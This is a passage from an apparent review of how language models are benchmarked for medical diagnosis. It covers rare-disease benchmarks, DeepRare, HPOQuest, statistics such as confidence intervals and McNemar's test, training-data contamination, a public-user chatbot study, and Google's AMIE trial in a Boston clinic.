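*Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts at an even earlier point in the patient's care. The study took three of RareBench's public sets, kept only findings a doctor could obtain at a first visit, and turned the HPO terms back into ordinary language. The models then chose which of 30 specialties the patient should see. Across these and two other sets, Claude Opus 4.5 chose an acceptable specialty 71.4% of the time and GPT-5.1 69.5%. These models are much newer than those in most rare-disease studies, but the task is easier than diagnosis, and many patients had more than one acceptable specialty.

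### The phenopacket studies

A phenopacket is a standard computer file that describes one patient. It uses HPO terms to list the findings that doctors observed and those they ruled out, so "no seizures" is recorded differently from seizures that were never mentioned. It can also include the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, and the age at which each problem began, which preserves some of the timing that a plain list loses.

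*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) used 5,213 of these files, which curators had prepared by hand from 726 publications. The files cover 378 genetic diseases and average 16 HPO terms each. A program turned each file into a short description that gave the patient's sex and age, then listed present and absent findings.

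Seven language models read the descriptions and returned ranked lists of diseases. Exomiser, a traditional program that many genetic laboratories use, received the same files. It compares the patient's HPO terms with the known effects of each gene, including effects in animals, and normally also analyses the patient's DNA. Reese and colleagues gave it only the findings, so that all the systems had the same information.

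Reese and colleagues scored the models' answers using Mondo, a disease classification that links OMIM, Orphanet and other systems. A program matched 94% of the answers to a Mondo entry. The program accepted a general name such as "geleophysic dysplasia" for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2, because no one can identify the genetic subtype from symptoms alone. The same rule applied to Exomiser. They chose automatic scoring partly because, in an earlier study of 80 journal cases, two human graders had agreed on only 66% of the scores.

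| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, findings only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, best language model | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

Exomiser also led in every subgroup, including the 1,805 patients with the fewest recorded findings. The result is solid for the models tested, but they were old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. The versions of OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o dated from August and September 2024.

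The format may have favoured Exomiser too. It is designed to take HPO terms as input, while the language models got a bare list instead of the prose they are mostly trained on. The Monarch Initiative, a research consortium, developed both Exomiser and Mondo. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune or prompt-tune the models, either of which might have raised their scores, and that the files may lack details from the original reports.

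Another concern is that traditional tools draw on disease descriptions that partly come from the same publications as the test cases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) removed this overlap for its own search program but not for Exomiser, so it advises against comparing Exomiser's scores with the corrected ones. In its tests, Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 21.2% of patients with less rare diseases and 13.3% of those with ultra-rare ones. Both figures are well below 35.5%, but naming the gene is harder than naming the disease. Bardet–Biedl syndrome, for example, can result from faults in any of at least 22 genes.

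*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield et al., 2025) tested whether the language of a case description affects diagnosis. Medical experts had already translated the HPO into many languages, so a program could produce the same 4,917 cases in ten of them by swapping in the translated terms. GPT-4o's top-1 recall ranged from 16.9% in Japanese to 20.6% in Dutch, with 19.9% in English.

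The percentages exclude cases in which GPT-4o gave no usable diagnosis, one in English and 247 in Japanese. Counting these as errors would lower the Japanese score to 16.1%. Even so, the differences are small for languages with such unequal amounts of training text.

This is good news for doctors who work in those languages, but it doesn't extend to their patients, because every description used expert translations of standard medical terms. Those terms leave out the slang, idioms and vague phrases in which languages differ most. The prompt also stated that the patient had a genetic disease, which a family doctor wouldn't know.

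### Long lists from hospital notes

Curated files are short because someone has already selected the relevant findings. To test what happens without that selection, Eiz AlDin and colleagues used a language-model program to extract rare diseases and HPO terms from American hospital notes, and four medical students checked whether each disease was genuine. The resulting 145 patients averaged 128 findings each, eight times as many as in the phenopackets.

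Llama 3.3 70B, the best of five open models, ranked the patient's rare disease first in 20.3% of cases and in its top ten in 40.1%. In most of the failures, the models ranked other diseases higher even though the patient's listed findings included at least one typical of the disease.

The low scores partly reflect the benchmark's design. A patient with a rare blood disorder may be in hospital for a broken hip, and most of the 128 findings would then have nothing to do with the answer. However, doctors do have to separate old problems from new ones every day.

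### DeepRare

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* appeared in *Nature* on 18 February 2026, six days before the phenopacket study by Reese and colleagues, and seems to reach the opposite conclusion. DeepRare, a system built around a language model, averaged a top-1 recall of 57.2% from coded findings alone, almost 24 percentage points higher than the next best method.

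The preprint *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a central model, by default DeepSeek-V3, receives the patient's findings and calls on other programs. Some search the web and medical databases. Another looks for similar patients in a library of 67,795 cases, most of them from published reports that the RareArena project had processed. Two traditional tools, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, suggest diseases. The central model proposes candidate diagnoses, searches for evidence on each and rejects those that don't fit. If it rejects them all, it starts again with a wider search.

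The two studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Reese and colleagues | Zhao, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,213 from publications | 5,426 from seven public sets |
| Traditional tools, findings only | Exomiser | PhenoBrain, PubCaseFinder |
| Best language model alone, top-1 | o1-preview, 23.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.4% |
| Best system, top-1 | Exomiser, 35.5% | DeepRare, 57.2% |
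| Scoring | program using Mondo | GPT-4o as judge |

The papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest, since in both, language models working alone ranked the right disease first in at most a third of cases. Zhao, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average top-1 recall on five sets rose from 26.1% alone to 54.7% inside DeepRare, and that swapping the central model for another made little difference. DeepRare's lead therefore comes mainly from its tools, searches and stored cases.

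Zhao, Wu and colleagues also conclude that language models outperform traditional tools, but they did not test Exomiser on findings alone. Reese and colleagues ran that test but did not include DeepRare, so neither paper can establish whether DeepRare or Exomiser is better at diagnosing from findings.

The models in the two papers are also of similar age. Those in the DeepRare comparison, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and early 2025. They are slightly newer than o1-preview, which may explain part of the difference between 23.6% and 33.4%. Both studies are too old to show how the models of late 2026 compare with Exomiser.

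DeepRare and Exomiser were compared directly on patients with genetic data. On 168 patients from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 69.1% and Exomiser for 55.9%. On 162 patients from a children's hospital in Hunan, the scores were 63.6% and 58.0%. DeepRare uses Exomiser to analyse the DNA, so these results show how much a language model can add to Exomiser, but not that it can replace Exomiser. Without the genetic data, DeepRare scored 39.9% on the Shanghai patients.

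The searches raise a different problem, because many test cases come from published papers and a system that searches the web may find the paper describing the patient. Zhao, Wu and colleagues removed identical cases from the library, but this would not catch a second report of the same patient with a slightly different list of findings. DeepRare's top-1 recall was 78% on the published MME cases and 29% on American hospital records. These results are consistent with the concern but don't prove it, since the hospital records are also messier.

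The comparison with doctors used 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital. Five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases put the right diagnosis first 54.6% of the time, and DeepRare did so 64.4% of the time. The physicians could use search engines but not AI. Both they and DeepRare saw only the HPO terms, so the physicians had to diagnose without hearing the patient's account, examining the patient or asking questions.

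DeepRare's errors also show a limit of the codes. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which its top five diagnoses didn't include the right disease. In 41%, DeepRare had given the wrong weight to the findings, for example by relying on a common antibody and neglecting a very low enzyme level that pointed to the answer. Information content is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. In another 38.5%, DeepRare had named a disease so similar to the right one that HPO terms alone could not separate them. A better model could correct many of the weighting errors, but telling such similar diseases apart requires genetic tests or other information that the list of HPO terms doesn't contain.

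### Asking for the next finding

Every diagnostic test so far supplies all the findings at once. Zhao, Wu and colleagues built a part of DeepRare that questions patients, but could not evaluate it because they found no suitable dataset.

*HPOQuest* (Zaripova, Navab and colleagues, 2026) turned RareBench's four public sets into a symptom-inquiry task. The system starts with three of a patient's HPO terms and can ask about up to 20 more. A simulated patient answers from the stored list. If the system asks about abnormal eye movements and the list contains nystagmus, the simulated patient replies that there is a more specific finding, and the system can then ask about specific types. As in MDDial, the simulated patient answers "no" about anything not on the list.

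After each "yes", HPOQuest ranks the diseases again by how often patients with each one have the confirmed findings. It then gives every possible question a score for each of the 50 leading diseases and adds these up:

score = (1 + 4π) × P × r × b

Here π is the current probability of the disease, P is the share of its patients who have the finding, and r is the finding's rarity across all diseases, which is almost the same as information content. The bonus b is 3 if P is at least 55% and no more than 2% of all diseases list the finding. Otherwise, b is 1.

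Suppose one disease has a probability of 50%, and each of two findings occurs in 60% of its patients. The first finding occurs in 10% of all diseases, so its score is 3 × 0.6 × 2.30 × 1 = 4.1. The second occurs in 1% of all diseases, so its score is 3 × 0.6 × 4.61 × 3 = 24.9. HPOQuest asks about the second because a "yes" would be much more informative.

Zaripova and colleagues compared HPOQuest with two systems that had the same three findings and asked nothing. One was DeepRare without its case library, and the other was a language model with web search. All three used Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model. The table gives top-1 and top-5 recall in per cent, with a last row calculated from the others:

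| Set | Cases | DeepRare | Model with web search | HPOQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 2.5 / 5.0 | 35.0 / 50.0 |
| HMS | 88 | 12.5 / 22.7 | 18.2 / 29.5 | 15.9 / 25.0 |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 28.6 / 39.2 | 27.0 / 39.5 | 28.6 / 45.1 |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 33.2 / 48.9 | 29.8 / 52.6 | 27.6 / 49.0 |
| All | 1,122 | 29.1 / 42.1 | 27.0 / 44.7 | 27.3 / 45.9 |

The paper highlights gains of up to 30 points in top-1 recall and 45 points in top-5 recall. Both come from MME, where a 30-point gain amounts to 12 patients. Over all 1,122 patients, HPOQuest put the right disease first slightly less often than DeepRare, but its top-5 recall was about four points higher.

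Even the gain on MME may not come from the questions, because HPOQuest also gives its language model a list of candidate diseases from Orphanet and HPO data, which the two other systems lacked. For nine of the 40 patients, the right disease was already among the 15 best matches to the three starting findings. HPOQuest put it first for seven of them, while DeepRare found none, even when it received every recorded finding. A fairer test would give the other two systems the same list and leave out only the questions.

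The initial findings are also more informative than those in a typical consultation. For most patients, two of the three are those that occur in the fewest diseases, and the third is random. A real consultation more often begins with a common complaint such as tiredness or clumsiness, and the rare sign may emerge later if someone looks for it. Many HPO terms also describe findings that only an examination, a blood test or a scan can reveal, so Zaripova and colleagues intend the questions for clinicians. The mother in the invented case, for example, could answer a question about her son's eyes but not one about cysts in his cerebellum.

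## Sample size, disease mix and cases seen in training

HPOQuest's 30-point lead on MME is a difference of only 12 patients out of 40, so a different group of 40 might have given a noticeably larger or smaller lead. Every benchmark score has this kind of uncertainty, because researchers can test a system on only some of the patients they want to draw conclusions about. Testing more cases reduces the uncertainty, but it doesn't correct for a benchmark whose mix of diseases differs from the clinic's, or for cases that a language model saw during training.

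### How far chance can move a score

The dialogue system of Liu and colleagues diagnosed 65% of Muzhi's test cases correctly, and there were 142 of them. A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit such a result. For a percentage, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of correct answers, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.65 and n = 142, this gives

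(0.664 ± 0.080) / 1.027 = 57% to 72%

The simple classifier scored 59% with the opening message alone and 71% with the whole record. Both figures lie inside the interval, so these totals don't show that the system gained anything by asking questions.

The 65% comes from 5,000 simulated conversations, but these replay the cases of the same 142 children about 35 times each. With 5,000 different children, the interval would be 64% to 66%. Replays average out any randomness in the system's behaviour, so they measure its performance on these 142 cases more precisely, but they provide no information about other children.

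Language models often give different answers to the same case, so newer studies also run each case several times. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times each. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of runs. Treating the 1,220 runs as separate patients would give a confidence interval of 73% to 78%, while a sample of 61 would give 63% to 85%. The more consistently a model answers each case, the closer the correct interval is to the wider one. For their significance tests, Lopez and colleagues sensibly used a statistical model that allows for some cases being harder than others.

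Reworded versions of a case raise the same problem. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested advice on questions that family doctors had sent to specialists. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 cases and ten variants of each. The researchers therefore used a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole cases at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each case's variants together. They recalculated the score for 10,000 such draws and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

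### Two systems on the same cases

When two systems answer the same cases, their total scores leave out useful information. These are invented results for two pairs of systems on Dxy's 104 test cases:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 70 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Second pair | 75 | 1 | 9 | 19 |

In both pairs, A diagnoses 76 cases correctly (73.1%) and B diagnoses 84 (80.8%). Only the cases that one of them diagnoses correctly and the other doesn't help to decide which is better. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the correct one in any of these cases. In the first pair, B is correct in 14 of 20, and the exact form of McNemar's test gives a 12% probability of a split at least that uneven by chance. In the second pair, B is correct in 9 of 10, and the probability is 2%. By the usual 5% threshold, only the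 second pair gives good evidence that B is better, although the totals are identical.

Researchers can therefore make their comparisons much more useful by publishing the result for every case, though the totals are sometimes enough. On Dxy, the best system that Xu and colleagues tested got only one more patient right than the second best. This means the two systems' separate successes, the patients that one got right and the other got wrong, also differ by one. A paired test then finds no evidence of a difference, however many such patients there were.

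Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, tested ten language models on the Dxy cases and averaged each model's top-1, top-3 and top-5 recall. The scores ranged from 70.9% to 78.3%. A score of 75% on 104 cases has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 82%, which is wider than the spread of the ten scores. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, came second on Dxy but last on a sample of 300 DDXPlus patients. Some of the differences in ranking on Dxy are probably due to chance.

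Large tests can also fail to separate systems with similar scores. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave language models 3,076 medical exam questions. A majority vote of twelve models scored 88.0% and the best single model scored 88.3%, a difference that was not significant on McNemar's test. They also conclude from overlapping confidence intervals that the four leading models cannot be separated. That conclusion is less secure, since a paired test can detect a real difference between systems whose intervals overlap.

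### Few patients per disease

RareBench's screening task has 33 cases covering three rare diseases. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4 had a recall of 62.5% for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. They do not give the number of ALS patients, but the published percentages fit 8 patients with ALS, 7 with the second disease and 18 with the third. GPT-4 would then have identified 5 of the 8 ALS patients, with a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 31% to 86%.

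One patient changes such a score a lot. GLM4, a Chinese model, identified one fewer ALS patient than GPT-4, which gave it a recall of 50%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its recall for the third disease from 61.1% to 66.7% because it identified one more of the 18 patients.

The main task has 2,185 cases, so GPT-4's overall top-1 recall of 32.3% is fairly precise, with an interval of 30% to 34%. But the task averages only about five cases for each of its 421 rare diseases. Even if a system gets all five cases of a disease right, the interval for that disease is 57% to 100%. The benchmark can measure average performance across these diseases, but it can't show which ones a system recognises reliably.

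### Ruling out dangerous misses

For safety, the absence of a mistake is often the result of interest. Suppose a system makes no dangerous miss in n cases. If its true miss rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, researchers need about 300 cases with no misses, or about 470 with one miss.

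All these cases must be ones in which the miss could have happened. A bound on missed heart attacks requires 300 patients with heart attacks, and a test set of 300 people with chest pain contains far fewer. For a disease with five cases in RareBench, a perfect record is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. (The rule itself gives 60%, because the approximation is poor for very small samples.)

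A system that misses 1% of patients has a 37% chance of missing none in 100 cases, so a perfect result on 100 cases is weak evidence. On NOHARM, the lowest rate of potentially severe errors was 2.9%. Even a system that made no such errors on the 100 original cases could have a true rate of up to 3%. The variants of those cases would lower this bound only slightly if the system handled all variants of a case alike.

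Both the rule and the Wilson interval assume that the test cases are a random sample of the patients of interest. Published cases and filtered hospital records are not random samples, so the real uncertainty is greater than either formula gives.

### The mix of diseases

A system's overall accuracy can change with the mix of diseases, even if its accuracy on each disease stays the same. Given the full record, the 2018 classifier's accuracy ranged from 34% for dyspepsia to 93% for bronchitis, and was 71% overall on Muzhi's mix of cases. In a hypothetical clinic where half the children have respiratory infections, 20% have dyspepsia and the rest are split equally between the other two diseases, it would be right 60% of the time.

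The mix matters even more when a system raises an alarm about one disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and it is the same as recall for that disease. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves alone. The positive predictive value, the chance that an alarm is right, also depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the disease:

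predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This is the result for 100,000 people when sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%:

| Prevalence | People with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The system performs equally well in both rows, but the second has so many healthy people that the 5% who get a false alarm vastly outnumber the patients the system finds. RareBench reports only recall for its screening task, so readers cannot calculate how often an ALS alarm would be right.

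DDXPlus deliberately alters the disease mix by moving every yearly disease rate into the range from 10% to 100%. A disease at the 10% minimum would make up at most about 2% of the patients, because all 49 diseases have rates at least that high. The larger effect is on the ratios between diseases, which can shrink from 20,000:1 to 10:1.

In the table above, an alarm is 18 times as likely in a person with the disease as in one without it (90% compared with 5%). Suppose a patient's symptoms are also 18 times as likely with the rarer disease of such a pair as with the more common one. In DDXPlus, the odds of the rarer disease are then 18 to 10, so a system that names it will be right 64% of the time. Among real patients, the odds are 18 to 20,000, and the same answer will be right 0.09% of the time.

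Researchers can correct for this if the system reports probabilities. They multiply each disease's probability by its real-world rate, divide by its rate in the generator, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. In the example, the correction lowers 64% to 0.09%. It requires reliable real-world rates, and researchers can't apply it to a published top-1 score, which contains no probabilities.

### Cases seen in training

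Contamination means that a model's training data included the test cases or their answers. Companies train language models on huge amounts of web text, and benchmarks are on the web both as downloads and as copies on other sites. Even if a benchmark is private, a case can enter the training data through the journal article it came from. The model may then recall the diagnosis instead of working it out.

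Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they look for traces of it in the model's answers. *EarlyDx* cut radiology reports from MIMIC, the American hospital collection, in the middle of their findings and asked models to continue. It compared each continuation with the real one and with a randomly chosen report, because radiologists use many stock phrases. An open model reproduced no run of ten tokens from the hidden text. Two commercial models reproduced a few such runs, the longest of which was twelve tokens. Stock phrases could account for a run of that length, so the result doesn't show whether these models had seen the reports.

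Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices of exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of 2,576 questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. The gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without the choices.

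These gaps have a limited effect on the total score. If a model can reconstruct a quarter of the questions and loses its whole advantage on them, its score falls by 0.25 × 7.4 = 1.9 points, or by 3.6 points when the choices are hidden. Hiding the choices had a much larger effect, lowering average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. The method is only a rough guide because a model can sometimes infer a question from four distinctive choices, easy questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer, and a model may have seen a question that it can't reconstruct.

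### Cases dated after training

A model can't have memorised a case that appeared after its training data ended. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and compared each model's score on the full set with its score on the cases posted after its cutoff. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on the later cases, by at most 3.99 points. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *LiveClin*, where GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older case reports and nearly 10 points less on those published after its cutoff.

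Both teams acknowledge a second explanation, that the models' medical knowledge was out of date. This is especially plausible for *LiveClin*, whose questions continue through treatment and long-term care. The newer cases may also be harder. That would lower most models' scores together, so the count of 32 out of 38 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Yan and colleagues tried to separate the causes by letting six models search medical sources while working on cases from January 2026. Without search, Qwen3-14B scored 15.5% on the full set and 8.7% on the January cases. With search, its January score rose to 15.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on the full set and 36.8% on the January cases, and search raised its January score only to 37.2%. Search helped all six models, which suggests that missing knowledge was part of the problem. But the comparison doesn't include search on older cases, where scores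 might have improved just as much.

Other results show no drop on newer cases. Lopez and colleagues found no consistent advantage for journal cases published before the models' cutoffs, but with only 61 cases they could easily have missed one. Even with the cases split evenly around a cutoff, the difference between two scores near 80% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. On SDBench, the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 newest cases than on the full set, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce.

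### DyGen and other rewritten cases

Rewriting a case reduces the advantage a model gains from having memorised its wording. DyGen, Zhang and colleagues' case generator, starts with a case from DxBench, DDXPlus or Dxy and finds a disease similar to the correct diagnosis. It then adds one of four traps: a mistaken self-diagnosis (a patient with sinusitis might say they have gum disease), distracting medical history, irrelevant details about the patient's life, or undue emphasis on a minor symptom. A language model then rewrites the text in the style of a particular kind of person, and a checking program sends faulty questions back for revision.

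Zhang and colleagues compared DyGen with two general methods that mostly rephrase questions or add noise. The scores are averages of top-1, top-3 and top-5 recall, in per cent:

| Model | Original cases | Self-Evolving | DyVal2 | DyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 73.0 | 69.7 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.8 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 62.4 |

Zhang and colleagues present the results as evidence that fixed benchmarks overestimate the models, and mention contamination as one reason. The table gives little support for contamination. If the models had relied on memorised wording, Self-Evolving should have lowered their scores too, but it slightly raised them. DyGen's larger drop more likely comes from its traps, because the questions became easier when Zhang and colleagues left them out. The finding is still useful, because real patients arrive with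 mistaken self-diagnoses.

Some rewritten questions may also be faulty, since reviewers judged the look-alike disease suitable in only 26 of 30 sampled pairs. The statistical test is also weak. Zhang and colleagues report a significant drop (p < 0.001) based on ten random subsets, each with 80% of the questions. Any two subsets share most of their questions, so they are not independent experiments.

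NOHARM's cases are disguised versions of real consultations at one hospital, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Doctors chose changes to each case that shouldn't affect the right advice, but every model did worse on the changed versions. A model's score can therefore drop when cases are rewritten even if it never saw the originals in training.

### Private test sets

The most direct protection against contamination is to keep some cases secret. NOHARM published part of its benchmark and kept the rest private, then deliberately contaminated two models to test whether it could detect the contamination. It put the public cases and answers into the input of Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained the small model MedGemma 1.5 4B on them. Both then scored nearly perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the other models tested showed this pattern.

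The check works well for a model that has learned the whole public set. It would be less sensitive to a model that saw a few cases once among billions of documents, a situation the researchers did not test. Private cases can also leak when researchers send them to a company's servers, so the team asked the providers of specialised medical tools not to store them.

### A million synthetic patients

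A generator can produce new patients after a model's training has ended, so the model cannot have memorised them. It can also produce enough cases to make sampling error negligible; with a million, the margin of error on any accuracy score is at most 0.1 percentage points. But the score measures accuracy on generated patients, and adding cases does not reduce any difference between them and real patients.

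A larger sample can make a wrong conclusion look more certain. In the earlier influenza example, independent sampling gave 10% of patients chills without a fever. Suppose the true figure is 1%. If 10% of the generated patients have chills alone, the confidence interval is 6% to 17% for a sample of 100 and 9.9% to 10.1% for a sample of a million. Both intervals exclude the true figure. If one of 100 real patients has chills alone, the interval is 0.2% to 5.4%, which is wide but contains the true figure.

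When a system has been trained on generated patients, testing it on new cases from the same generator can show whether it has memorised individual patients, but not whether it has learned the generator's rules. Al-Ars and colleagues discovered how badly naive Bayes performed with unfamiliar symptoms on SymCAT only by changing the generator, because adding patients from the original table, however many, would not have revealed the weakness.

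## From benchmark score to use with patients

A benchmark score describes how a system did on a set of test cases. Anyone who concludes from "it diagnosed 90% of the cases" that "it is safe to use with patients" also assumes that:

1. the people who will use the system resemble the test patients in age, language and general health,
2. they describe their illness in the same way,
3. they have the same diseases in the same proportions,
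4. each kind of mistake does as much harm in practice as it costs in the score, and
5. people give the system the facts it needs and act on its answers as the test assumes.

Benchmarks already give reasons to doubt some of these assumptions. Gemini scored lower with lay people than on published case reports, and an alarm that is usually right when a disease is common is usually wrong when the disease is rare. The other assumptions can be tested only with people. Researchers have run a randomised experiment with members of the public, a study of a chatbot in an American clinic, and trials with health workers in Kenya and Nigeria.

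Even if all five assumptions held, 90% accuracy could be dangerous in one place and a great improvement in another, depending on what care patients would otherwise get.

### The public and three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026; preprint title *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*) is the clearest test of how people use a model's answers. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on how urgently each person needed care, using five options from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

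The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose one of the five options and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The models did well when they received the full scenario and answered alone. These are the results in per cent:

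| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model named one while chatting with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Model alone chose the right urgency | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right urgency in less than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the right urgency about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

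On average, the models in the table named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone and in 69% of conversations with participants. The rate fell by 26 points because the model and the participant didn't exchange enough information. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant left important facts out of the first message. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording also changed the models' answers unpredictably. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. The model's advice to one was to seek emergency care, and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

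Participants also struggled to pick out the relevant suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Neither of two tests without human participants predicted these results. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them had scored below 20% in the study. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that received the scenario and consulted the chatbot. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of urgency in 57.3%, much better than the real participants did.

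The simulated users didn't raise every chatbot's score by the same amount, so their scores weren't reliable for ranking chatbots either. When a chatbot scored ten points higher on urgency with simulated users, it scored only two to three points higher with people. For naming conditions, the two scores were unrelated. The simulated users were also too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right urgency or none did. These simulated users had a simple design, and more elaborate ones might behave more like people.

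The experiment's participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or panic. Naming the condition is less important than getting help in time, and the chatbots made no significant difference to how well participants judged urgency. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people will do better with them.

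### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has interviewed real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025 and reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced on Google's blog in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

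Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. Another physician watched every chat live and had to stop it if anyone was in danger, if AMIE distressed the patient or gave potentially harmful advice, or if the patient asked to end it.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 completed chats. By the rule of three, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. Supervisors did make remarks to three patients, once to check for a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports up to six chats in which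 supervisors corrected or added something. These safety results are for AMIE with a doctor supervising, so the study can't show how patients would have fared without one.

Eight weeks after the appointments, physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. For the 98 patients who had attended, AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and in its top seven in 90%.

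These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference diagnosis was largely the judgement of a clinician, who in most cases had received AMIE's list beforehand. If the list influenced that judgement, AMIE was scored partly against its own suggestions. AMIE's accuracy did tend to be higher for these patients, but their illnesses may have been easier to recognise.

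Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's result is more impressive because only the clinicians could examine the patient. But the clinicians also had access to AMIE's interview, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

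The patients were also a select group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and the results cover 98 of them. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, English as their main language and a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency. Pregnant women and people with mental health complaints could not take part. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, while about half of the participants were under 50.

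Two people had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to talk about something other than the complaint in the clinic's records. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other had a mental health problem. A benchmark case with a fixed opening complaint can't reproduce this mismatch.

The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care. Google Research announced a randomised trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. It later described the trial as ongoing in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, and has not yet published results.

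### Health workers with a second opinion

Some systems advise the clinician instead of the patient. AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for a moderate concern. A red alert signals a possible danger, and the clinician must read it before continuing but need not act on it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship but are not doctors.

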